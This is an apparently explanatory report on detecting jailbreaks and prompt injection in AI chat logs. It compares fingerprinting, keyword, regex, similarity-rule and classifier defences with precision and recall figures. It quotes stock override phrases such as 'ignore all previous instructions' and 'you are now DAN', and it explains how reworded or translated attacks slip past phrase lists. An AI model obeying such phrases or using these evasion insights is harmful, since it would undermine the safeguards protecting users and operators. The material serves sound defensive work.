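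Eight of the nine experts who tried the program agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to find. Jin and colleagues don't measure how many jailbreaks it missed, and the filters in both searches excluded any conversation that the moderation system had not flagged. The map may also slow down above ten million points. Reviewers read full conversations, so the researchers say companies need an agreement with users about when staff may do this.

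### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Privacy rules may prevent one team at a company from reading another service's conversations. Gill and colleagues at Microsoft designed BinaryShield for this situation and published it in September 2025. In their example, a company has one AI assistant for businesses and another for consumers, and must keep the two sets of prompts separate. If the business service detects an attack, it sends a fingerprint of the prompt to the consumer service, which searches its own log for similar fingerprints.

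BinaryShield makes the fingerprint in four steps:

1. It replaces personal details with labels, so that a request to move money from a named customer's account becomes "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]".
2. It computes an embedding of the redacted text.
3. It replaces each positive number in the embedding with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of the bits at random.

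Here are the last two steps for a prompt and its paraphrase, using made-up embeddings of only eight numbers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the prompt | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.44 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.29 |
| Embedding of the paraphrase | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.09 | −0.39 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Bits of the prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
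| Bits of the paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt after random flips | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrase after random flips | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and their bits differ only in position 7, where both numbers are close to zero. The random flips, in bold, raise the Hamming distance from 1 to 3. With hundreds of bits, related prompts usually stay much closer to each other than unrelated ones.

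A setting called α controls the noise. BinaryShield keeps each bit with probability

*p* = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At α = 2, the value in most of the tests, *p* is 0.88, so about 12% of the bits change. The method comes from survey research, where people answer a sensitive question after a private random step that sometimes reverses the answer. Nobody can be sure that a particular answer is true, but researchers can still estimate the overall share of each answer.

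The receiving service compares the fingerprint with those in its log and reports only how many fall within a chosen Hamming distance. The design also includes details such as the region and the tools the model used, to help rule out accidental matches. Gill and colleagues had no public data with such details, so they tested only the prompt's fingerprint.

### Results on reworded attacks

Gill and colleagues took jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected and asked GPT-4o to write variants, either by replacing between one and 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. Each attack and its variant formed a matching pair. An equal number of non-matching pairs each contained two unrelated benign prompts. Gill and colleagues tested their method against SimHash on these pairs.

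Both methods were nearly perfect with up to ten words replaced. The table gives the results for larger changes, with BinaryShield at α = 2. Recall is the share of matching pairs found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Change | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words replaced | SimHash | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 20 words replaced | BinaryShield | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
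| Paraphrase | SimHash | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | BinaryShield | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Replacing 20 words is a small change to these jailbreaks, which average about 400 words. Paraphrasing is a more useful test, and BinaryShield does clearly better on it. SimHash's F1 of 0.77 is not much better than the 0.67 a program would get by calling every pair a match, which would give it a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

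The second test was closer to searching a log. Gill and colleagues hid the paraphrased attacks among WildChat conversations, then used each original attack as a query and ranked the entries by similarity. With 100,000 entries, BinaryShield did nearly as well as unprotected embeddings:

| Where the right entry appeared | BinaryShield | Unprotected embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.2% | 85.3% |
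| In the top three | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| In the top five | 92.9% | 96.5% |

A larger log hardly affected the result. With only 10,000 entries, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first for 81.1% of queries. On WildJailbreak, another set of jailbreaks, it did so for 93.8% of queries among 100,000 entries, compared with 99.3% for unprotected embeddings.

BinaryShield was also about 38 times as fast as searching with embeddings, because a computer can compare bits more quickly than long lists of decimal numbers. It searched 100,000 entries for 968 attacks in 0.38 seconds, against 14.52 seconds with embeddings. Its fingerprints took up 37 megabytes, while the embeddings took up 2,366. The embeddings were stored as 64-bit numbers, and Gill and colleagues note that the more common 32-bit numbers would halve their size.

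### How far the results apply to real logs

The first test was easier than real use because each benign pair contained two unrelated texts, comparable to a recipe request and a coding question. A defender also has to distinguish a role-play jailbreak from a harmless role-play prompt, or a jailbreak from a security researcher's question about it, and the test had no such pairs.

Even when texts are unrelated, false matches add up in a large log. With 100 matching and 100 unrelated pairs, a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.92 mean about 95 correct matches and eight false ones, so about 8% of the unrelated pairs are wrongly matched. If the same rate applied to a log of 100,000 unrelated prompts, comparing one shared attack with the log would produce about 8,000 false matches. The service would need a stricter distance limit and would then find fewer paraphrases.

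Gill and colleagues also chose the best distance limits using the same data they reported results on. They acknowledge that these limits may not suit other attacks or organisations. A service that has never seen an attack's paraphrases can't choose its limit this way, so it would probably score lower.

GPT-4o wrote all the variants, in English, and people who reword jailbreaks may make different changes. As a check, the researchers ran 500 original attacks and their paraphrases through Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter for attack prompts. It detected 80.4% of the originals and 78.0% of the paraphrases. Most of the paraphrases were therefore still recognizable as attacks, but the test doesn't show whether they still worked on a model.

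Every query in the log test had a matching entry, but a real service will often receive a fingerprint of an attack that none of its users has sent. The search can still rank the five nearest entries, and the test cannot show how often an analyst would mistake one of them for the attack.

The test may have made BinaryShield look worse than it is, because Gill and colleagues treated the WildChat conversations as benign. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 copies of seven jailbreaks among about a million of those conversations. A random sample of 100,000 would contain nearly 1,000 of these. If one ranked above the hidden paraphrase, the test would count an error, even though an analyst would want to see that copy.

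### The privacy setting

Lower values of α flip more bits, which protects the prompt better but makes matching less accurate. Gill and colleagues measured this with 50,000 log entries:

| α | Bits flipped | Right entry first | Right entry in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44.1% | 64.9% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62.4% | 82.8% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| Unprotected embeddings | None | 86.0% | 96.6% |

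At α = 0.1, BinaryShield flipped 47.5% of the bits and never ranked the right entry first. Matching was also worse at low α in the test on pairs of paraphrases. F1 was 0.65 at α = 0.25, slightly worse than calling every pair a match, and rose to 0.90 at 1.5 and 0.95 at 3.

The guarantee behind α is local differential privacy, which limits how much more likely a published value can be under one original value than under another. For a single bit at α = 2, the limit is a factor of e², or about 7.4, so someone who sees the published value can't be sure of the original bit.

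But each fingerprint in the paraphrase test had 768 bits. BinaryShield flips each bit independently, so the limits for the bits multiply. In the worst case, two prompts' fingerprints differ in every bit, and the limit for the whole fingerprint is e^(2 × 768), or e^1536. This number has 668 digits, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The log test's storage figures imply fingerprints of 3,072 bits, which would raise the exponent to 6,144.

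Lowering α enough to fix this would make the fingerprints useless. α would have to be 0.013 to bring the exponent for 768 bits down to 10, which is still a weak guarantee. BinaryShield would then flip 49.7% of the bits, which is barely different from replacing the fingerprint with random bits.

Prompts may be hard to recover even with a weak guarantee, because reducing each number to its sign removes information and redaction removes many names before the embedding is computed. Gill and colleagues argue that these steps and the noise make reconstruction practically impossible, but they didn't test this by attempting it. They did confirm on 500 prompts that the noise flipped as many bits as the formula predicts, though this doesn't show that the noise is enough to prevent reconstruction.

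Someone who receives a fingerprint can test guesses about the prompt behind it. If they guess correctly and compute the prompt's bits without noise, about 92 of the 768 bits will differ from the fingerprint at α = 2, whereas two random sets of bits would differ in about 384. The gap is large enough that a rough paraphrase of the prompt should also stand out. This follows from the system's purpose, which requires a service to recognise paraphrases of attacks it already knows.

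### Counting noisy fingerprints

BinaryShield adds new noise each time it fingerprints a prompt, so two fingerprints of the same prompt are almost never equal. A given bit differs between them if the noise flipped it in exactly one of the two, which has a probability of 2 × 0.119 × 0.881, or 0.21. On average, about 161 of the 768 bits differ. The chance that all of them match is less than one in 10⁷⁸.

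The same-prompt rule would therefore put every fingerprint in its own group. Splitting fingerprints into blocks and looking for one exact match doesn't help either. Allowing for 161 differences would require 162 blocks of four or five bits, and unrelated fingerprints would match in many of them by chance.

In the speed test, BinaryShield made about 250 million comparisons a second. At that rate, comparing one attack with 300 million stored fingerprints would take just over a second. A program could still compare all pairs in a log of one million prompts in about half an hour, but 300 million prompts would take more than five years. BinaryShield is therefore much better suited to searching for a known attack than to looking for unknown repetition.

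Repetition also makes the noise less effective. Suppose a service shares five fingerprints of the same prompt, one for each user who sent it. A recipient can tell that they belong together because they differ from each other much less than unrelated fingerprints do. The recipient can then take the most common value at each position, which leaves about 11 wrong bits, compared with 92 in a single fingerprint. With 11 copies, the expected number of wrong bits falls below one. The random flips then offer no protection, although the recipient still has only the signs of the embedding, not the text.

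A service can avoid this by sharing one fingerprint for each attack and counting copies internally with a keyed hash. Or it can use the keyed hash to choose which bits to flip, so the same redacted text always has the same fingerprint. The service can then group exact copies, and collecting more of them reveals nothing new about the prompt. Paraphrases would still have different flips, so the service would have to find them by Hamming distance.

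The match counts that services send back can include the same person more than once. If the business assistant finds two matches and the consumer assistant finds one, all three could come from one person with accounts on both. Each service can count its distinct users before reporting a total, but removing the overlap between services requires comparing user identities.

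## Keyword and signature rules

A keyword rule flags any prompt that contains a chosen phrase or pattern. It can detect an attack the first time anyone sends it, but somebody has to know the wording in advance. Counting repeated prompts can find a jailbreak that no analyst has read, but only after several people have sent it.

Keyword rules also need the text of the prompt, while counting needs only a hash. In Singh and Nagdev's design, a rule that searches the log can check only the 80-character prompt sample, which is a small part of a long jailbreak. The same rule could check the whole message if it ran inside the application.

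### A list of seven phrases

The simplest keyword rule is a list of phrases. Singh and Nagdev publish a function that converts the prompt to lower case and rejects it if it contains any of seven phrases. Four are instructions to the model, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and three are attempts to extract the system prompt.

Two of the seven phrases, "you are now DAN" (a reference to the Do Anything Now jailbreak) and "pretend you are not an AI", can never match. They contain capital letters, but the function converts the prompt to lower case before comparing them.

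The list also misses the attack in the article's own sample log. That prompt tells the model to "ignore previous instructions" and reveal its system prompt, but the listed phrase has the extra word "all". The list mentions system prompts only after "disregard your" and "repeat your", so those phrases don't match either. The article's suggested test of the check includes "all", so it passes without revealing the problem.

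Another sample record shows Azure's content filter blocking a prompt that does begin with the listed phrase. If the keyword check had been running, it would have rejected the prompt before it reached the filter.

Converting the phrases to lower case would fix the two that never match, but it would also create false matches. "You are now Daniel, a customer in a café" contains "you are now dan", and "pretend you are not an airline employee" contains "pretend you are not an ai". Requiring each phrase to end where a word ends would prevent both, although the check would still reject a user who names the model Dan. A developer can find phrases that never match by running each one through the check as an automated test, and two of the seven tests would fail here.

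The function asks the user to rephrase a rejected prompt, whereas the content filter's error message includes a request ID, so a sender can tell which defence stopped the prompt. Using the same vague message for both would reveal less. Singh and Nagdev call the list a first line of defence and warn that sophisticated attackers will get past it.

### A keyword search without keywords

singhabhi offers a Sentinel query under the heading "Suspicious Keywords in Prompts", with examples such as "ignore", "jailbreak" and "pretend". The query searches for none of these words. It is the one that compares prompt samples with a list of forbidden questions, and it does so with the operator `in`.

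According to Microsoft's documentation, `in` tests whether a value equals one of the listed elements, so it can't match part of a sentence. If the list is a table with several columns, `in` uses only the first. Here the first column holds content policy numbers, and the fourth holds the questions. At best, the published query could find a message that consists of a policy number, but it can't find even the short questions that an exact comparison could match.

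A real keyword search needs a different operator. Microsoft lists several, including `contains`, which finds a string anywhere in the text, and `has`, which finds whole words. Searching for "DAN" with `contains` would also return "dance", "guidance" and "attendance". `has` avoids these but ignores case, so it finds people called Dan. `has_cs` requires the capitals as well. A short version of the intended search could read:

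```
| where full_prompt_sample has_any ("disregard", "jailbreak", "roleplay")
    or full_prompt_sample has_cs "DAN"
```

Rules run on the log can search only the 80 characters it keeps from each message. The developer can instead run the rules on the full message when it arrives and log the name of any rule that matches, without storing more of the user's text.

### Regular expressions and scores

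A regular expression describes a pattern instead of a fixed phrase. For example, `ignore.*system` matches any line in which "ignore" comes somewhere before "system". Splunk, a SIEM vendor, uses such patterns to search prompts sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* searches a field called `Subject_Title`, which holds the prompt text in logs exported from Microsoft's compliance portal. It selects prompts that contain "act as", "bypass", "ignore", "override", "pretend you are" or "rules=", scores each one, and flags those that score 2 or more.

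| Order | Pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pretend you are", later followed by "amoral" | 4 |
| 2 | "act as", later followed by "entities" | 3 |
| 3 | "ignore", "bypass" or "override" | 3 |
| 4 | "rules", any spaces, then "=" | 4 |
| 5 | Anything else | 1 |

The first pattern that matches sets the score, so the scores for several suspicious phrases aren't added together. A prompt with both "ignore" and "rules=" gets 3, even though "rules=" alone gets 4. A plain "act as" or "pretend you are" gets 1 and is never flagged, but "override" gets 3. The rules therefore flag a question about how to override a method in Java. They also flag a prompt with the Italian word "signore", because it contains "ignore".

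The score affects only the order of the results. Every flagged prompt adds a risk event with a risk score of 20 to the user's record, and none raises an alert by itself.

Splunk marks the rule as experimental, leaves it off by default and lists its unit and integration tests as failing. It warns of false positives from AI ethics research, security testing, training material and academic discussion. It doesn't mention ordinary requests to ignore a column in a spreadsheet, which are probably far more common in an office.

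The rule runs every hour and covers the hour that ended ten minutes earlier, but an administrator has to export the prompts by hand. If Splunk dates each record by when the user sent the prompt, no scheduled search will cover prompts exported the next day.

A second rule, Splunk's *M365 Copilot Agentic Jailbreak Attack*, flags a prompt that matches any of five regular expressions. Its description differs from its code. The description refers to a field called `PromptText`, phrases such as "from now on" and "you are now", and a count of different warning signs in each session. The search uses the field `Subject_Title` instead, contains neither phrase, and does no counting.

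The patterns don't require whole words, so "persona" also matches "personal". Another pattern looks for "every" or "all" followed later by "prompt", so it matches "call the customer back promptly". This rule is also experimental and has failing tests.

### Similarity to a list of phrases

A rule can measure how closely part of a prompt resembles a phrase, instead of requiring an exact match. LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that connects applications to many models, makes this comparison before it forwards a request.

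The source code in LiteLLM's *Prompt Injection Detection*, from April 2025, builds phrases from three lists. It combines 11 openings, such as "ignore" and "do not follow", with seven optional adjectives, such as "previous", and four optional endings, such as "and start over". After it discards combinations of one or two words, 376 phrases remain.

The program compares each phrase with every stretch of the prompt of the same length. The score is 2*M* / *T*, where *M* is the number of characters in matching blocks and *T* is the combined length of the two strings. An earlier version of LiteLLM rejected prompts that scored above 0.7, before the threshold moved to a separate settings file.

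LiteLLM's *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection* gives an example prompt that starts with "Ignore previous instructions" and then asks about the weather. That phrase isn't among the 376 phrases, but "ignore previous and start over" is. The two share 22 of 30 characters in matching blocks, so the score is 44/60, or 0.73, which is just high enough to reject the prompt.

Loose comparison of short phrases also flags harmless text. Any text that ends in " and start over" shares at least 15 of the 19 characters in "skip and start over", so it scores at least 0.79. A user who writes "delete the draft and start over" is rejected. LiteLLM's developers removed the shortest phrases in March 2024 to reduce such errors, but they kept "do not follow", which has three words. A message to a tutor that says "I do not follow your argument" contains that exact phrase.

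The check covers tool outputs and text attachments as well as the user's message, so it can detect some indirect injections that a hash of the user's message would miss. It rejects requests with a PDF, audio or video file unless the operator allows such files through unread.

The comparisons take time. Checking a 3,000-word report (about 18,000 characters) against the 376 phrases requires nearly seven million comparisons. xr843 (2026), a contributor to the project, reports in *fix(security): fix prompt injection detection* that large inputs could block the proxy for 60 to 90 seconds, long enough for its servers to fail their health checks and restart.

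LiteLLM logs a rejected prompt only in detailed debugging mode, so in other modes the security team has no text to check for false positives.

### Testing rules on innocent text

The table shows the results of applying all four rules to six innocent prompts and to the attack from Singh and Nagdev's sample log. The LiteLLM results assume a threshold of 0.7.

| Prompt | Microsoft's list | Splunk's scores | Splunk's five patterns | LiteLLM |
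|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain why 'ignore all previous instructions' is an attack" | Flagged | Flagged (3) | Passed | Flagged |
| "Pretend you are a lighthouse keeper" | Passed | Passed (1) | Passed | Passed |
| "Pretend you are an amoral art dealer in my novel" | Passed | Flagged (4) | Passed | Passed |
| "Act as an interviewer and ask about my personal statement" | Passed | Passed (1) | Flagged | Passed |
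| "What are your instructions for returning a kettle?" | Flagged | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| "Delete the draft and start over" | Passed | Passed | Passed | Flagged |
| The attack in the sample log | Passed | Flagged (3) | Flagged | Flagged |

Each rule flags at least one harmless prompt, and Microsoft's list flags two and misses the attack. These prompts were chosen to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often each rule is wrong in practice.

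A security lesson that quotes an attack word for word is the hardest case for keyword rules, because a rule that checks only wording can't distinguish a quotation from an instruction. Cloudflare, which sells a prompt filter, warns that creative writing requests can also resemble injections.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, for indirect injections. In April 2026 it reported that most matches from a simple pattern search were harmless, and that many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google then used the patterns only to select pages, used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text was out of place on the page, and had people review the results. A company can likewise use keyword rules to choose which entries in its own log to read.

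### Reworded and translated attacks

A phrase list detects only the wordings that its author thought of. An English list can't match a translation, and even a small change of wording can evade an exact match. For example, a rule for "ignore all previous instructions" misses "ignore previous instructions". Adding translations and synonyms helps, but each new phrase can also produce false positives, and few security teams can judge which phrases are ordinary in 30 languages.

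*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well regular expressions work when a defender writes them after seeing an attack. The study used six jailbreak methods and let the defender see as few as one successful example of each. One language model wrote about 1,000 variations per method. For each example and variation, a second model had up to five attempts to write a regular expression that matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts.

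With one example of each attack method, the patterns cut the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 15. They did clearly worse against altered versions of the methods, some of which translated words or changed their spelling. Without the variations, attacks succeeded about twice as often across both tests. A classifier trained on the same examples did better against the altered attacks.

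Every defence in the study increased refusals of harmless prompts, by an amount that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The six jailbreak methods were programs that generated new prompts, so the patterns might work better against people who paste the same jailbreak from a website. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the defender could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Counting repeated prompts is one way to find the first examples.

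### Shared rules and attack texts

Defenders can also share rules. NOVA is an open-source framework, modelled on YARA, for writing rules about prompts. Portland State University's *YARA and YARA-X* describes YARA as a tool that identifies malicious software by combining text patterns, byte sequences and logical conditions.

A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of test. The first searches the prompt for keywords or regular expressions, the second compares the prompt's meaning with a sample sentence, and the third uses a language model to answer a question about the prompt. The last two have adjustable thresholds. A final condition sets which tests must succeed.

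A rule's error rates depend heavily on how many of its tests must match. Suppose three tests each detect 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of innocent prompts, and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires any one test to match would detect 99.2% of attacks but flag about 3% of innocent prompts. A rule that requires all three would flag only one innocent prompt in a million but detect just 51% of attacks. Real tests often fail on the same prompts, so the differences would be smaller.

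NOVA's developer, Thomas Roccia, also developed PromptIntel, a shared collection of attack prompts. dogesec, which develops software for exchanging threat data, argues for sharing the NOVA rule instead of the literal prompt, because a literal prompt matches only exact copies of itself. The literal text is also useful for counting, because a defender can hash it and search for the hash in old logs that contain no readable prompts for a rule to match.

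Attackers can read public rules and test a prompt against them before sending it. A company can keep private any rules it writes from its own logs.

### Writing a rule from a frequent prompt

singhabhi's 14-day frequency query is a good place to look for new rules, since it shows a text sample beside each count. The analyst first has to confirm that a frequent text is an attack and then choose a passage from its template that is likely to recur. Aligning a group of near-copies shows which passages they share.

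The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the group contains 200 prompts from one 300-word jailbreak template, and the company still has the full text of two weeks of prompts. The analyst considers three passages for the rule.

| Passage | Found in the group | Other attacks found | Innocent prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pretend you are" | 200 | 50 | 4,050 | 6% |
| An unusual 12-word sentence | 184 | 29 | 2 | 99% |
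| The whole template | 120 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The opening phrase is too common to use as a signature. Matching the whole template produces no false positives but misses 80 of the 200 prompts, because those senders changed a few words. The 12-word sentence is the best choice. It also finds 29 attacks outside the group, perhaps because someone reused the sentence in another jailbreak.

Once the application logs the rule's name, the same-prompt query can group by rule instead of by hash. The 184 matching prompts then form one group even if every payload is different, and the query can count the users who sent them. One rule can therefore catch the shared template that exact counting misses, including later versions that keep the sentence.

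### Testing it on past prompts

Testing a rule on the prompts the analyst used to write it makes the rule look better than it is. A fairer test is to write the rule from the first week's copies of an attack prompt and count how many of the second week's copies it matches. Even this test covers only attacks the analyst knows about.

Testing for false positives takes many harmless prompts. If a rule wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Peng and colleagues had 6,000 harmless prompts. A rule that matches none of 6,000 could still plausibly flag one in 2,000, or 50 a day in an application that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day. An analyst would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no match to be reasonably confident that the rule would wrongly flag fewer than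 one a day in that application.

The prompts used to test a rule should all be different, since 10,000 copies of one greeting test the rule only once. False positives also add up across rules. A thousand rules that each flag one innocent prompt in 100,000 could together flag up to 1% of innocent prompts.

If the company doesn't keep full prompts, the developer can run the new rule on live traffic without blocking anything. The application logs each match and keeps the text of matching prompts for a short time, so an analyst can read them. After two weeks, the team can decide whether the rule should raise alerts or block prompts. Blocking requires higher precision than alerting, because a false match stops an ordinary user. If the rule blocks prompts, the application must log the rejected ones with a user ID and a hash, or they will be missing from the counts.

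### When to retire a rule

A rule should have a record of who wrote it, when, and which attack it came from. Without this, nobody will know later whether the rule is safe to remove.

Low precision is the clearest reason to retire a rule. Precision can fall even when the rule hasn't changed, for example when a company starts a security course and hundreds of employees quote the attack. The team can try narrowing the pattern before retiring the rule.

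A lack of matches is weak evidence that a rule is no longer needed. Some of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied circulated for months, so one that hasn't appeared for a few weeks may return. The rule may also be broken. Microsoft's two phrases with capital letters, for example, would show no matches however many people used them. Before removing a rule that has stopped matching, the analyst should test it on the original attack.

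The team should also retest the original attack when the application switches models. If the attack no longer works, the rule can log matches without blocking them. Those matches may still show which accounts are trying old jailbreaks, and these accounts may later try newer ones that no rule covers.

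## Classifiers compared with counting

A classifier is a trained model that scores a single prompt as benign or malicious. It can flag a jailbreak that no keyword rule covers, even the first time it is sent, when the prompt has a count of one. But every classifier flags some harmless prompts and misses some attacks, and tends to miss more as attackers change their wording.

### Training, scoring and the threshold

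A developer starts with prompts that people have labelled as benign or malicious, and usually with a language model already trained on general text. The model reads a prompt and outputs *p*, the estimated probability that it is an attack. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for an attack and −ln(1 − *p*) for a benign prompt. A benign prompt has a penalty of 0.11 if its score is 0.1 and 2.30 if its score is 0.9, so confident mistakes change the model most. After enough examples, the model gives high scores to prompts that resemble the labelled attacks, even if their wording is new.

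Labelling prompts takes a lot of work. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) built a detector for one small application, a platform where medical students interview simulated patients. Two people labelled each of 2,302 prompts, and six people rated every prompt on four scales, such as professionalism and medical relevance, which comes to about 55,000 ratings.

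The application flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. To aim for a 5% false positive rate, a developer can score 200 benign prompts and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the 200 exceed it.

That rate may not hold for other prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested research detectors that read a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, a detector called MTK flagged 12% to 27% of benign prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model.

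Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but MTK then missed many more attacks. With one model, Llama 2, its average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. A developer should set the threshold on the application's own traffic and remeasure the detection rate at that threshold.

### Azure Prompt Shields and Cloudflare's score

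Some companies offer classifiers as a service, so developers don't have to train their own. According to Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025), Prompt Shields checks both the user's prompt and outside content such as documents and emails. It can therefore look for indirect injections, which a hash of the user's message misses. A feature called Spotlighting helps it distinguish trusted from untrusted input. Microsoft's security product, Defender, turns Prompt Shields' detections into alerts.

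Microsoft says the service produces fewer false positives because it uses context, but gives no error rates. Without a false positive rate, the 80.4% detection rate that Gill and colleagues measured is not enough to calculate the service's precision.

Cloudflare gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99 and describes the likelihood of an injection as high for scores below 20, moderate for 20 to 49 and low for 50 or more. A customer can block prompts that score below 20, or make the sender pass a challenge first if the score is below 40. A rule can also combine the score with other evidence, for example by blocking prompts that score below 30 and probably come from a bot.

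Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40 without blocking them. The customer reads the flagged prompts, lowers the threshold if many are harmless, raises it if attacks are getting through, and only then turns on blocking. A customer who reads only flagged prompts won't find attacks that scored 40 or more, so they also need to read a sample of the unflagged prompts.

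### Precision when attacks are rare

Most prompts are harmless, so a classifier with a low false positive rate can still flag more harmless prompts than attacks. If a share *a* of prompts are attacks, and the classifier catches a share *d* of them and flags a share *f* of harmless prompts, then

precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Piet and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. If an application received a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks, a detector with those rates would flag 980 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts. Its precision would be 980/10,970, or about 9%.

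At a stricter threshold, the same detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 958 attacks and 999 harmless prompts, for a precision of about 49%. The stricter threshold would miss 22 more attacks but avoid 8,991 false alarms. At one minute per prompt, an analyst would need 33 hours to read all the flagged prompts, instead of 183.

| Attacks per million prompts | Precision at 98% detection, 1% false positives | Precision at 95.8% detection, 0.1% false positives |
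|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

The share of attacks varies between applications. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in about 19,700 WildChat prompts, or about 2,700 per million. The true share is probably higher, because they read only the 1,200 prompts that led a test model to produce a toxic response. Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven jailbreak prompts appeared in WildChat, and their counts would put the figure close to 10,000 per million. A company's internal assistant probably receives fewer attacks than WildChat's public chatbots did.

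Precision measured on a test set can be misleading for the same reason. The most precise classifier that Nguyen and colleagues report had a precision of 75% on 281 unseen prompts. Their results imply that 61 of those prompts were jailbreaks and that the classifier caught 50 of them but also flagged 17 of the 220 others. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would give a precision of 1%.

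### Error rates in recent tests

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the text that an AI agent receives from its tools. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it had changed.

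The table shows five of the detectors. The false positive rates are at the default threshold, and the detection rates are at a threshold that gives 1% false positives. BIPIA is a third test set, with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
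| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Some of the false positives were on ordinary text. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. If an agent stopped whenever PIGuard flagged a tool output, it would fail 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

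Liu found that a detector worked best on inputs in the same form as its training data. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which explains its score on that test. It also includes most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing those attacks and 56% of the outputs containing other attacks, so having seen an attack didn't help when the surrounding text was different.

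*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including general language models asked to judge each prompt. On two public collections of prompt injections, PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.6% but had a false positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%. PIGuard's result here is far better than its 2.1% on AgentDojo, so a buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong detector.

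General models did better on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. Many of these benign prompts were harmless requests inside a jailbreak template, and Waibl and colleagues labelled them benign because of the request. A security team might still want to know about them, since the sender may be testing whether the template works.

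In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless long inputs in tasks such as summarising emails and screening résumés, but its false positive rate in Liu's test was close to zero. Length may explain part of the difference. Developers are instructed to split long text into segments of 512 tokens for Prompt Guard, and Liu used the highest score of any segment. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 40 segments would have a 33% chance of at least one.

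All these tests used published attacks, so detection rates would probably be lower against attackers who adapted to a particular detector. Liu left out closed commercial services, so those results don't apply to Prompt Shields or Cloudflare's score.

### How jailbreaks changed during 2023

To measure how quickly a classifier becomes outdated, Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat.

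About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, where visitors voted on which ones worked, and sampled ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, they weighted templates by total votes, to represent beginners who use whatever is popular. The rest of the time, they weighted them by how fast the votes were rising, to represent experienced users who follow the latest jailbreaks.

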